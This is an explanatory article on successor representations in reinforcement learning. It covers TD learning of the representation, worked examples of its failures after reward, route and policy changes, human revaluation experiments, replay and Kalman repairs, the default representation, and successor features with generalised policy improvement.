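# Successor representations in reinforcement learning: exploration, credit assignment, generalisation and their limits

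## What the successor representation stores and how it is learned

The successor representation (SR) is a table that predicts, for each situation an agent can be in, how many times it will visit every situation from then on, with sooner visits counting for more. Peter Dayan proposed it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993) for reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning by trial and error from rewards. Engineers have since built it into learning programs, and neuroscientists use it as a model of how the brain maps places. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) surveys both uses.

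A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a square of a maze. The agent takes an action, moves to another state and receives a reward, which is a number attached to the state. It chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which may involve chance. The standard theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Later rewards are discounted by multiplying them by a factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards under a given policy. An agent that has good values for the neighbouring states can act well by moving to the best of them, which is why much of reinforcement learning is about estimating values.

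Exploration, credit assignment and generalisation are recurring difficulties in reinforcement learning. Exploration means finding rewards the agent has not met yet, which often requires leaving behaviour that already yields reward. Credit assignment means working out which earlier states and actions led to a delayed reward. Generalisation means applying what the agent learned in one state or task to similar ones.

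### Learning a prediction from the next prediction

The patient way to estimate a value is to follow the policy to the end of the episode, add up the discounted rewards and average over many episodes (the Monte Carlo method). Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. After one step from state s to state s′ it compares the old estimate V(s) with a slightly better-informed one, namely the reward at s plus the discounted estimate for s′:

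δ = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

Here δ is the TD error, and the learning rate η, often around 0.1, sets how far one observation moves the estimate. Although this method corrects one estimate using another, it converges to the true values when a table holds one number per state, and does so faster than Monte Carlo, according to *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018). The paper is mostly about what goes wrong without the table, which matters below.

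### The definition, and a chain of three states

Fix a policy. The SR is a matrix M with one row and one column for each state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy:

M(s, s′) = E( Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. The starting state counts with weight 1. Entries can be well above 1 because the agent may return to a state. In a small maze example from Carvalho and colleagues, where the agent moves at random, the entry is 5.97 for a state close to the agent and 0.16 for one farther away.

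Now take an environment with three states, where the agent always goes from A to B to C and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 the matrix is:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose C has a reward of 10 and the other states have none. The value of a state is the sum of the entries in its row of M, each multiplied by the reward at that column's state. This gives 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. If a reward of 5 then appears at B, the value of A becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.6. The agent has to learn only one new number, the reward at B, because it still walks the same way and so M doesn't change.

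The same arithmetic works for any number of states. Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy. Then P² holds the probabilities of being in each state after two steps, Pᵗ after t steps, and the discounted visits add up to

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

where the identity matrix I is the visit to the starting state. Everything after the I is γP times the whole series again, so

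M = I + γPM

In this equation, the expected discounted visits from s are the present visit plus γ times the expected discounted visits from the next state. Collecting the terms in M gives (I − γP)M = I, so M = (I − γP)⁻¹. The inverse exists because γ is below 1, which makes the series M = I + γP + γ²P² + … converge. Value is the same series multiplied by rewards, V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …, so V = MR. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes the SR, which contains no rewards, as part of the ordinary solution for value.

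Mathematicians knew this matrix long before 1993. Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* that it is essentially the fundamental matrix of Markov chain theory. Millidge (2025) shows in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* that it is also, up to scaling, personalised PageRank, which ranks the nodes of a network by their closeness to a chosen node. For a walk that never ends, row s of (1 − γ)M gives the share of time a random walker spends in each state if it jumps back to s with probability 1 − γ at every step.

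### Learning the matrix from experience

An agent could estimate P and then invert I − γP, but the inversion is expensive when there are many states. TD learning avoids it. The equation for M has the same form as the equation for value, with a visit standing where the reward stood, so the same update works. After a step from s to s′, for every state j:

δ(j) = 1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + ηδ(j)

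The error is now a vector with one entry per state. The learning rule doesn't use reward, so an agent can learn M while exploring a maze that has no rewards.

In the chain, learning can start from a matrix of zeros, and η can be 1 because nothing is random. After one walk from A to the end, each row records only the visit to its own state: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1). On the second walk, the step from A to B produces the error (0, 0.9, 0), because row B now contains a visit to B that row A lacks. Row A becomes (1, 0.9, 0), and row B then becomes (0, 1, 0.9). The third walk brings row A to (1, 0.9, 0.81), so the prediction about C has moved back one state per walk.

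In a stochastic environment, η = 1 would make each row reflect only the latest transition from its state. Smaller learning rates average over many transitions, and Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman use 0.1 for most of the simulations in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. Gershman and colleagues describe a version that speeds up the slow backward travel with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states. Each error updates all of those states in proportion to how much of their trace remains. If the trace fades only by the factor γ at each step, a single walk fills in the whole matrix for the chain. They also show that the temporal context model, an existing theory of how people recall lists of words, is equivalent to this learning rule as long as each word occurs only once in the list.

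Some papers start counting visits at the next state rather than the current one, so numbers from different papers may not be directly comparable. Gershman and colleagues, Carvalho and colleagues, and *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) all start at the next state, which gives M = P(I − γP)⁻¹. Under that convention, row A of the chain is (0, 1, 0.9), and a reward of 10 at C gives values of 9, 10 and 0. The two conventions lead to the same choice of action, because switching between them shifts and scales the values of all actions in a state equally. Dayan's original form had no discounting and counted visits until the episode ended, according to *dayan1993*, a researcher's reading notes on the paper. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the SR that way.

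### Between storing values and storing a map

Reinforcement learning methods mostly fall into two camps, and the SR makes most sense as a compromise between them.

Model-free methods store values and nothing about how the environment works. They can choose an action with a lookup, but they adapt slowly when something changes. If a reward of 5 appears at B in the earlier chain, where the stored values are 8.1, 9 and 10, a model-free learner with η = 0.1 leaves A's value unchanged on its next walk, because it updates A before it reaches B. On the walk after that, it raises A's value from 8.1 to 8.145, while the correct value is 12.6.

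Model-based methods store the one-step transitions and the rewards, and compute values when needed, either by simulating possible futures or by sweeping through all states repeatedly until the values settle. Each sweep takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |A| actions and |S| states, or about four million operations with four actions and a thousand states. In return, a local change in the environment requires only a local change in the stored model.

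| Method | What it stores | Work at decision time | If a reward changes | If a route closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Values | Lookup | Relearn the value of every state that leads there | Relearn the value of every state that led through it |
| SR | Long-run visits M and rewards R | A weighted sum over states | Relearn that reward | Relearn the row of M for every state that led through it |
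| Model-based | One-step transitions P and rewards R | Simulation or repeated sweeps | Relearn that reward, then plan again | Relearn that transition, then plan again |

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that model-based and model-free agents differ in kind, not in learning speed. A model-based agent that has learned of a change in one place can choose correctly from a distant starting point on its first attempt. A model-free agent generally has to travel from that starting point to the change before its choice at the starting point can improve.

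When rewards change, the SR can produce the model-based result with about as much computation as a model-free method, but when transitions change, it has to relearn its entries. If the way from B to C closes and the episode now ends at B, a model-based agent corrects one transition, while an SR agent has to remove the C entries from both row A and row B. In a larger environment, it has to do the same for every state upstream. The matrix also has |S|² entries, so a thousand states need a million numbers, where a value table needs a thousand. Finally, the SR gives values for the policy under which the agent learned M, which may no longer be the best policy after the rewards change. Carvalho and colleagues call the result "a good first guess", which seems fair.

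### Dayan's argument about likeness between states

Researchers now usually promote the successor representation for its flexibility when rewards change, but Dayan (1993) started from the question of which states a learner should treat as alike. A large environment has too many states for each to have its own table entry, so the learner has to describe states with sets of numbers and share what it learns between states with similar descriptions. Coordinates are the obvious description for a maze, but they work badly near walls, because two squares on either side of a wall have almost the same coordinates and may be a long walk apart.

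Penedones and colleagues show how much error this causes. They simulated an agent moving at random in a space with two separate rooms and a reward zone only in the lower one, and trained neural networks on 100 recorded trajectories to predict value from the agent's coordinates. The true value everywhere in the upper room is zero. The Monte Carlo network made errors close to the dividing wall, while the TD network overestimated values well into the upper room, because each update built on the estimates for neighbouring states and so spread the error from the wall. They call this leakage, and they prove for a simple chain that it must occur and that it spreads further as γ approaches 1.

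Dayan proposed that states should count as similar to the extent that their successors are similar, and that TD learning itself can supply a representation with that property. A state's row of M is such a representation. Two squares with a wall between them have different successors, so their rows differ. Dayan illustrated this on a navigation task, and Machado and colleagues redraw a similar case, in which a point the agent can reach quickly is closer in the representation than one behind walls. Stachenfeld and colleagues put a partly passable boundary across a simulated enclosure and measured the distance between the rows for points on opposite sides. That distance grew without limit as they made the boundary harder to cross. The rows are also good inputs for a linear learner. Since V = MR, a state's value is a weighted sum of the numbers in its row, with the rewards as weights, so even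 the simplest linear learner can represent it exactly.

*Navigating through Temporal Difference*, an earlier paper by Dayan, already contained the idea. It started from latent learning, the finding that rats which run a maze without any reward learn almost as much about it as rewarded rats do. Ordinary TD learning cannot do this, since without rewards it has nothing to predict. Dayan therefore added units that predicted the discounted future activity of the input units, each of which represented one location on a grid with a barrier. These predictions served as extra input for learning values and actions. The agent learned to reach the goal faster with these units, including when it had first wandered for 6,000 steps without reward. After 2,000 rewarded iterations, however, the agent took nearly the shortest path every time. The predictions had narrowed to that path and lost most of their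 information about the layout, which Dayan called "a severe limitation".

### From states to features

One row and one column per state is out of the question when the state is a camera image or the joint angles of a robot. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the recipe and replaced visits to states with features of states. A feature vector φ(s) describes a state by a short list of numbers. The assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = φ(s)·w, where the vector w of reward weights defines the task. The successor features of a state are the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors to come:

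ψ(s) = E( Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | s₀ = s )

Since w is the same at every step, it factors out of the sum, giving V(s) = ψ(s)·w. The TD rule carries over with φ(s) in place of the visit indicator, and its error vector has one entry per feature. Barreto and colleagues attach features to transitions and keep a separate ψ for each action in each state, which an agent needs to compare actions. For continuous states, the successor measure predicts time spent in regions of the state space.

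Barreto and colleagues motivate the weights with an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. We can apply this example to the chain by putting water at B and food at C, so that φ(A) = (0, 0), φ(B) = (1, 0) and φ(C) = (0, 1). Then ψ(A) = (0.9, 0.81). With weights of 5 for water and 10 for food, the value of A is 12.6, as before. If thirst raises the weight on water to 20, the value becomes 26.1, while ψ stays the same.

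The SR is the special case in which every state has its own feature. Each φ(s) is then a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position for s and 0 elsewhere. The discounted sum of these vectors along the agent's path counts discounted visits to each state, so ψ(A) is (1, 0.9, 0.81), which is row A of M, and w is the list of rewards. Using fewer features makes the table smaller. Barreto and colleagues observe that if only a few transitions ever carry reward, only that many features are needed, however large the environment.

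They also say the assumption about reward is not restrictive, because the reward could itself be one of the features. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) makes the same point about features that a network learns. This is true if the designer already has the reward when the features are formed, but it doesn't help with a reward introduced later. In the example with water and food, no choice of w can put a reward on A, because both of A's features are zero.

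## When rewards, routes or policies change

In the chain from A to B to C, M stayed correct when the reward changed because the agent had no choices to make. Most environments offer choices, and a new reward may then require new behaviour while M still describes the old behaviour. Changes to the routes make M wrong even without choices, as happened when the way from B to C closed.

### Two wrong answers from one table

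Suppose an agent at A can exit to X, which has a reward of 0.5, or go on to a fork, F. At F it can turn left to B, which has a reward of 1, or right to C, which has none. X, B and C end the episode. The agent has tried both turns and settled on the left. To compare actions it keeps one row for each action in each state, counting the discounted visits that follow if it takes that action and then keeps to its policy. With γ = 0.9 the rows are:

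| State and action | A | F | X | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exit | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A, go on | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| F, left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| F, right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Multiplying by the rewards gives 0.45 for exiting and 0.81 for going on, so the agent goes on and turns left, which is the best it can do.

Suppose the reward of 1 moves from B to C, and the agent learns this by starting at B and at C. The row for going on from A has 0.81 under B, which is now worth nothing, and 0 under C. The value of going on therefore drops to 0 and the agent exits for 0.45, although going on and turning right would be worth 0.81. If the agent started at F, it would turn right, because its rows there give 0.9 for the right turn and 0 for the left. But it learned the row for going on from A when it was still turning left at F. An SR describes the future only under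 the policy for which the agent learned it, a limit called policy dependence.

The mistake also tends to last, because an agent that exits never takes the step from A to F and so never updates the row for that step. If it occasionally explores by going on, and turns right at F, each such walk closes a tenth of the gap between the entry under C and 0.81, given a learning rate of 0.1. The agent needs eight of these walks before going on looks better than exiting.

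The second failure occurs when the reward is back at B but both turns at F now lead to C. An agent that starts at F and tries each turn can relearn both of F's rows perfectly, so it values both turns at 0. The row for going on from A still has 0.81 under B, because the agent has not walked from A since the change. At A, the agent therefore goes on instead of exiting, expecting 0.81, and gets nothing. This error does correct itself, because the agent keeps taking the step whose row is wrong. After six unrewarded walks, the value of going on has dropped below 0.45 and the agent exits.

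After a reward change, the stored rows still give the right answer as long as the best behaviour in later states stays the same. For example, if the reward at X rose to 1, exiting would be worth 0.9 and the agent would correctly switch at once.

Learning M while choosing at random, to avoid policy dependence, can still lead to bad choices. The row for going on would then have 0.405 under both B and C, so the agent would take a reward at C into account. But it would value going on at 0.405 wherever the reward was, and it would exit even in the original set-up, because the average includes wrong turns that it would never make. How much this matters depends on the environment. In a simulated maze, Russek and colleagues let an agent wander at random and then taught it about a new reward by placing it at the reward's location, and the random-policy SR gave the shortest route at once. Madarasz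 (2019), in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, put walls inside a maze so that a random-policy SR could not choose the best actions.

### What people do

Maze experiments going back to Edward Tolman tested whether rats adapt to new rewards and blocked paths without retraining. Adapting to a new reward is often taken as evidence of model-based planning, but an SR learner can do it too. Ida Momennejad and colleagues therefore designed two experiments, published in 2017, to distinguish SR learning from model-based planning.

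In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 games, each with three phases. In the learning phase they watched sequences of images that ended in money. One sequence ran through states 1, 3 and 5 to $10, and the other through 2, 4 and 6 to $1. After every five images the participants said which middle state they preferred, and the phase ended once they had picked the better state three times, or after 20 images. They then rated which starting state led to more money.

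The relearning phase began at the middle states, so participants did not see states 1 and 2 during this phase. In the reward revaluation games, the two rewards were swapped. In the transition revaluation games, state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Nothing changed in the control games. In the test phase, participants rated the two starting states again. Both changes make state 2 the better start by the same amount.

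A model-free learner still prefers state 1 in both cases because it has not revisited the starting states. A model-based learner switches to state 2 in both. For an SR learner with γ = 0.9, the row for state 1 has 0.81 under state 5, which makes state 1 worth 8.1 and state 2 worth 0.81. Swapping the rewards reverses these values immediately. Crossing the paths changes the rows for states 3 and 4 but not those for states 1 and 2, so the SR learner still prefers state 1.

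| Learner | Rewards change, best later choices stay the same | Transitions change | Rewards change, best later choices change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Model-based | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| SR learned by TD | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

People's behaviour matched none of the rows in the table. Their preferences shifted after both kinds of change, but more after reward changes than after transition changes (a difference of 2.89 standard errors, p < 0.01). Compared with the control games, where preferences barely moved, the shift was 10.14 standard errors larger after reward changes and 9.05 larger after transition changes. Participants also took longer to answer after transition changes than after reward changes.

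A mixture of model-free and model-based learning cannot produce this gap between people's adjustment to reward changes and to transition changes, because it would weaken both equally. Momennejad and colleagues explained the gap with a mixture of SR and model-based learning. That seems reasonable, but the gap is modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations of the differences between conditions, whereas the shift after a transition change is about 1.2 standard deviations above control. People mostly adjusted to transition changes, which an SR learner cannot do at all, so an SR can only be part of what they used.

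Another possible explanation is that people find transitions harder to learn than payments. Participants reached the learning criterion no sooner in one condition than in the other, which counts against this. The second experiment tested it more directly by adding policy revaluation, the case in the last column of the table. Participants now moved through a castle in three stages, choosing one of two rooms from the first room and then one of several final rooms with payments. In the policy revaluation game, only the payments changed, making a previously poor path the best one. The relearning phase had nine trials, none starting in the first room, and the test was a single choice there. If people are merely slow to learn transitions, they should do as well on this game as on ordinary reward revaluation. Participants again adjusted better to new rewards than to new transitions, but they also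 had difficulty with policy revaluation, as an SR account predicts.

Researchers are still testing rival accounts. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, 130 low-risk drinkers did a multi-stage task with the same kinds of change. The researchers simulated a model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and only 0.3 for transitions. This learner would adapt slowly to a transition change even without an SR. They also simulated an SR learned under a random policy, which can still handle policy revaluation because it includes some expected visits to every room.

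### Replaying old experience

Russek and colleagues tried to remove these failures while keeping most of the machinery of TD learning. In their simulated mazes, an agent using the ordinary SR learned by TD kept heading for a newly placed barrier, for the same reason that the agent at A walks to a fork that no longer leads to B. They then stored one-step transitions and recomputed M = (I − γP)⁻¹ at each decision. This solved the detour problem, because after one row of P is corrected, recomputing M corrects every affected row.

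The agent still failed when its policy had to change. The matrix P depends on both the maze's layout and the agent's habits, because it contains the probability of each move under past behaviour. The researchers trained the agent to reach one reward from two starting points, then introduced a larger reward in a corner it had learned to avoid. From the original starting point, it kept heading for the smaller reward. They could have let the agent take rewards into account when it computed M, but they ruled this out on anatomical grounds. In their account, the cortex predicts states and passes the predictions to the striatum, a deeper structure that attaches values to them. A computer program has no such restriction, but if it works out the best policy from P and R at every decision, it is doing model-based planning and saves no computation.

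Their third method, SR-Dyna, takes its name from Richard Sutton's Dyna, which updates stored values by replaying past experience between decisions. SR-Dyna stores each transition the agent makes and replays a random selection of them, favouring recent ones, to update the SR. The table, H, counts future visits to pairs of a state and an action. For a stored step from state s to s′ by action a, the agent first finds a*, the action at s′ that looks best under the current rewards, and then updates the row for s and a:

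H(sa) ← H(sa) + η(1(sa) + γH(s′a*) − H(sa))

The term 1(sa) counts the present visit. The important term is a*, which replaces the action the agent actually took. In the fork example, after the reward has moved to C, replaying the old step from A to F brings in the row for turning right, so the entry under C rises towards 0.81. The agent can learn to go on from A without having returned there since the change. Replay also corrects the predictions after a route closes, provided that F's rows are already correct when the agent replays the step from A. The preference for recent memories is needed here, because replaying an old memory of turning left into B would restore the closed route to the predictions.

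SR-Dyna needs a lot of replay. Russek and colleagues drew 10,000 samples to solve the policy revaluation maze, and they note that larger environments will need better ways to choose which memories to replay. H also takes more memory than M, with 16 million entries against a million when there are four actions and a thousand states. With too little replay, SR-Dyna behaves like an ordinary SR, which still adapts when rewards move, whereas Sutton's original method fails all three kinds of change.

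Replay could therefore explain why people partly adjust to new transitions. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening people's rest periods or filling them with distracting tasks, which should impair transition and policy revaluation but not reward revaluation. People's slow answers after transition changes look more like planning at the moment of choice than the result of earlier replay, which should leave little to work out by then. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* raises the possibility that some replay in the brain serves to keep an SR accurate as memories fade and the environment changes.

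### Correcting states the agent has not revisited

TD learning keeps a single estimate of each entry of M. In *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences*, Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess (2019) also track how uncertain each estimate is and how the errors in different entries are correlated. They use a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantities are the entries of M, and each step the agent takes provides a measurement. After a step from s to s′, the row for s minus γ times the row for s′ should equal 1 in the entry for s and 0 everywhere else.

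In the task with the two sequences, the learner has seen state 1 lead to state 3 many times. It is therefore fairly sure that row 1 equals a visit to state 1 plus 0.9 times row 3, even if it is unsure of both rows. So if it has underestimated the visits to state 6 from state 3, it has probably underestimated them from state 1 too. When the learner first sees state 3 lead to state 6, the filter raises its estimates of visits to state 6 from both states, although state 1 has not appeared again. Geerts and colleagues simulated the experiment with 50 trials in each phase, and the learner showed partial transition revaluation without replay.

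The Kalman learner matches people's preferences about as well as the replay account does, so preference scores alone are not enough to choose between them. It finishes all its updating before the test begins, so there is no obvious reason for it to be slower after transition changes.

The filter needs a great deal of memory because it stores a table relating every entry of M to every other. For n states, the table has n² × n² entries, which is 1,296 for six states and a trillion for a thousand. Geerts and colleagues mention compression as a remedy. They also note that the filter assumes M drifts slightly at random at each step, which suits gradual changes better than sudden ones, such as a door closing.

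They leave policy revaluation to later work, and the fork example shows why it is harder. The filter learns from transitions, not rewards, so moving a reward produces no error for it to spread. An error would arise only once the agent started behaving differently at F.

### Recognising an old situation

Madarasz's method keeps several SRs, which Madarasz calls maps, and infers which one applies. With each map, the agent stores a record of where rewards usually turn up when that map is in use. For each state, the record holds a discounted sum of the rewards the agent collected shortly before and after being there. As the agent moves, it compares its recent rewards with each record and raises the probability of the maps that fit. At every step it draws a map according to these probabilities and uses it to choose an action. The statistical model always leaves some probability for a new situation,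 so the agent can add a map when none of the old ones fits.

Madarasz tested this in a walled maze where the start and goal moved every 20 trials, and told the agents where each new goal was. The method took fewer total steps than a single SR or an agent with one map assigned by hand to each quarter of the maze. It also beat an adaptation of generalised policy improvement (GPI), which takes whichever action looks best under any stored policy. All the agents with several maps had four, and giving GPI ten made it worse, so a shortage of maps does not explain its results. With exploration bonuses added, the method kept its lead in a second maze with penalty squares and unannounced reward changes.

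It can also deal with some blocked routes. Madarasz simulated a maze for rats in which two routes led to the central goal and one of them was always closed. When the expected rewards failed to appear along the closed route, the agent lowered the probability of that map and switched to the one for the other route. It did not have to relearn any transitions because it already had a map for the open route. A new situation still requires ordinary learning. The agent infers which map applies from the rewards it collects, so an agent that always exits at A gathers no evidence about the fork.

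Madarasz also compared the maps with recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The comparison rests on the hypothesis that the hippocampus stores something like an SR, which Stachenfeld and colleagues set out in full in 2017. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Their firing also depends on rewards and on the animal's habitual routes, which is hard to explain on the usual view that they only mark where the animal is. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that a place cell's activity reflects the expected discounted visits to its spot from the animal's present position. They interpreted grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern of locations and sit in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, as a compressed code for the same predictions. Madarasz's model also offers an explanation for why, after rewards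 move, hippocampal activity flickers between an old pattern and a new one as the new one gradually takes over. The correlation that describes this takeover was 0.90 in the model and 0.95 in the animals. A weak point of the hypothesis is how the brain would learn M. The TD rule needs an error signal with one entry for every state, and Russek and colleagues do not assign that signal to dopamine, the brain chemical widely thought to carry TD errors for reward. They suggest that the brain could instead learn M by strengthening the connections between neurons for successive states, with a fading trace of earlier ones. Experiments have not yet identified the mechanism, so the recordings support a claim about what place cells represent but provide little evidence about how the brain learns it.

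### Best values from a default policy

All of these repairs relearn or swap an SR that is specific to one policy. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) instead altered the decision problem so that one stored matrix, which they call the default representation, gives the best values directly.

The agent has a default policy, for example moving at random, and receives a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's transition probabilities are from those under the default policy and is zero when they are the same. The agent tries to maximise its rewards minus this penalty.

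This helps because of what happens to the maximum. Ordinarily the best value at a state depends on the best action there, and taking a maximum over actions does not reduce to multiplying a matrix by a list of rewards. With the cost included, the agent chooses probabilities p(s′) for the next state, given the default probabilities d(s′), and the best it can achieve is

max over p of Σ p(s′)( v(s′) − λ log(p(s′)/d(s′)) ) = λ log Σ d(s′) exp(v(s′)/λ)

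The right-hand side has no maximum left in it. If z(s) stands for exp(v(s)/λ), the equation for the best values becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)/λ) Σ d(s′) z(s′)

This is linear in z, and it resembles the equation for the SR, with exp(r(s)/λ) in the place of γ. There is no separate discounting. Instead every non-terminal state must have a negative reward, so that long paths count for less. The default representation is the matrix

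Z = (diag(exp(−r/λ)) − P)⁻¹

where P holds the default transition probabilities and diag puts the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. Take the part of Z for non-terminal states, multiply it by the default probabilities of stepping into each terminal state, and then by the exponentials of the terminal rewards. The result is z for every non-terminal state.

In the fork example, let A and F each have a reward of −0.1, let the default be a random choice, and set λ = 0.1. Looking ahead from F, an SR for the random policy would average the rewards of 1 and 0 to get 0.5. The default representation averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm, which gives 0.93 because the better outcome dominates the sum. At A, the agent goes on with 96 per cent probability. Moving the reward from B to C changes only the turn the agent takes at F, and the agent has to relearn only the two rewards.

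Piray and Daw describe the drawback as specific, quantifiable biases towards the default policy. With λ = 1 in the same example, the agent goes on only 50.5 per cent of the time and makes the right turn 73 per cent of the time. A smaller λ brings the behaviour closer to the ordinary optimum but makes the numbers extreme. With λ = 0.01, a reward of 1 becomes exp(1/λ) = exp(100), which has 44 digits before the decimal point.

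Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out more of the theory. Piray and Daw had updated Z with a matrix identity that adjusts an inverse when a few rows change, which requires the full table. Tse and colleagues derived a TD rule that learns Z from single steps under the default policy. They also defined default features, which do for Z what successor features do for M. In a version with a row for each state and action, default features give the best policy for new terminal rewards without the agent knowing the transition probabilities. The TD rule for the default features ζ of a non-terminal state is

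ζ(s) ← ζ(s) + η( exp(r(s)/λ) ζ(s′) − ζ(s) )

At a terminal state, ζ is that state's feature vector. The agent obtains z by multiplying ζ(s) by a list of weights for the terminal rewards. Tse and colleagues report that the exponentials can cause numerical trouble, especially over long horizons. With λ = 1.3, which they used in some experiments, a single square with a reward of −20 multiplies a path's weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. They recommend the SR when all non-terminal rewards are equal, because the default representation performs no better in that case. They also tested the default representation for exploration.

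Two papers from 2026 reduce how much the agent has to store. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* stores only one column for each terminal state. With a thousand states, four of them terminal, that is 3,984 numbers, compared with a million in Z. In the fork example, the row for A is 0.184 for X and 0.034 for each of B and C. Multiplying these by the exponentials of the three rewards and adding gives z(A) = 773, or a value of 0.66. The learning rule is the one for default features, with one feature for each terminal state, and the paper proves that it converges if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The theory assumes that the agent can reweight the default transitions in any way, which holds when actions have deterministic outcomes but not generally when outcomes are random. *DROGO* (2026) uses the logarithm of the principal eigenvector of Z, which summarises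 Z with one number per state.

The default representation doesn't depend on a learned policy, but it does depend on the environment. Z contains the transitions and the non-terminal rewards, so a closed route or a new penalty along the way makes it wrong. A closed route also makes an SR wrong. Tse and colleagues compared default features with successor features in a maze of four rooms with four goals, changing only the rewards at the goals. The default features computed the best policy for each new set of rewards, apart from the effect of the penalty for deviating from the default policy. Successor features guaranteed only a policy at least as good as the ones the agent had stored, but they would also have handled reward changes elsewhere in the maze.

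## Reusing learned behaviour on new tasks with successor features

Successor features provide a guarantee about a new task only when the agent combines them with a rule for choosing among stored policies. Barreto and colleagues supplied such a rule for an agent that meets a series of tasks in the same environment, with only the rewards changing. Their agent keeps the ψ of each policy it has learned, rather than relearning a single ψ for every task, and compares all of them at every step.

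### The rule and its guarantee

The method assumes that one set of features fits every task, with a different w for each. The value of an action then works like the value of a state. Taking action a in state s and then following a policy π is worth

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

An agent that has stored ψ for ten policies can therefore compute each policy's expected return on a new task once it has that task's w. It can find w by regression, fitting the weights that best predict its rewards from the features it observes.

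Generalised policy improvement (GPI) then picks the action that looks best under any of the stored policies:

π(s) = the action a with the largest maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

With one stored policy, this is ordinary policy improvement, the step by which most value-based methods get better.

Suppose an apple shop and a bread shop are each one step from the start. At the apple shop the agent can stop, or walk one step further to the bread shop, where the episode always ends. The features are (1, 0) at the apple shop and (0, 1) at the bread shop. The agent has an apple policy, which goes to the apple shop and stops, and a bread policy, which takes the shortest way to the bread shop from wherever it is. A new task rewards both apples and bread, so w = (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, each stored policy earns 0.9 from the start. But the bread policy's ψ for first stepping to the apple shop is (0.9, 0.81), because the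 policy then walks on to the bread shop. GPI therefore visits both shops and earns 1.71, more than either stored policy.

The theorem is that GPI never does worse than the best stored policy, from any state and after any first action:

Q^GPI(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

To see why, write Qmax(s, a) for the right-hand side, and let the agent take action a, then one GPI action, and then follow whichever stored policy made that action look best. For every stored policy πᵢ,

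R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) max_b Qmax(s′, b) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) = Qᵢ(s, a)

The inequality holds because the maximum over all actions and policies is at least the value of the one action that πᵢ would take. So taking one step of GPI before returning to a stored policy gives a value of at least Qmax. By the same argument, the value never falls with each additional GPI step, and in the limit it is the value of following GPI throughout.

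If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.9. Taking a maximum makes this worse in practice, because the action with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. Barreto and colleagues therefore kept updating whichever stored ψ had determined the latest action, so that the agent would correct an overestimate by acting on it.

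They also bounded the distance from the best possible behaviour. If the rewards of two tasks differ by at most δ in any state, the best policy for one loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) on the other. With linear rewards, δ is at most the length of the longest feature vector, φmax, times the distance between the two weight vectors. Together with the theorem, this gives

Q*(s, a) − Q^GPI(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

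where Q* is the optimal value and the wⱼ are the tasks whose best policies the agent has stored. An agent should do well on a task that is close to one it has solved, which makes sense, but the factor 2/(1 − γ) makes the bound very loose, as an example below will show.

### Collecting objects and reaching for targets

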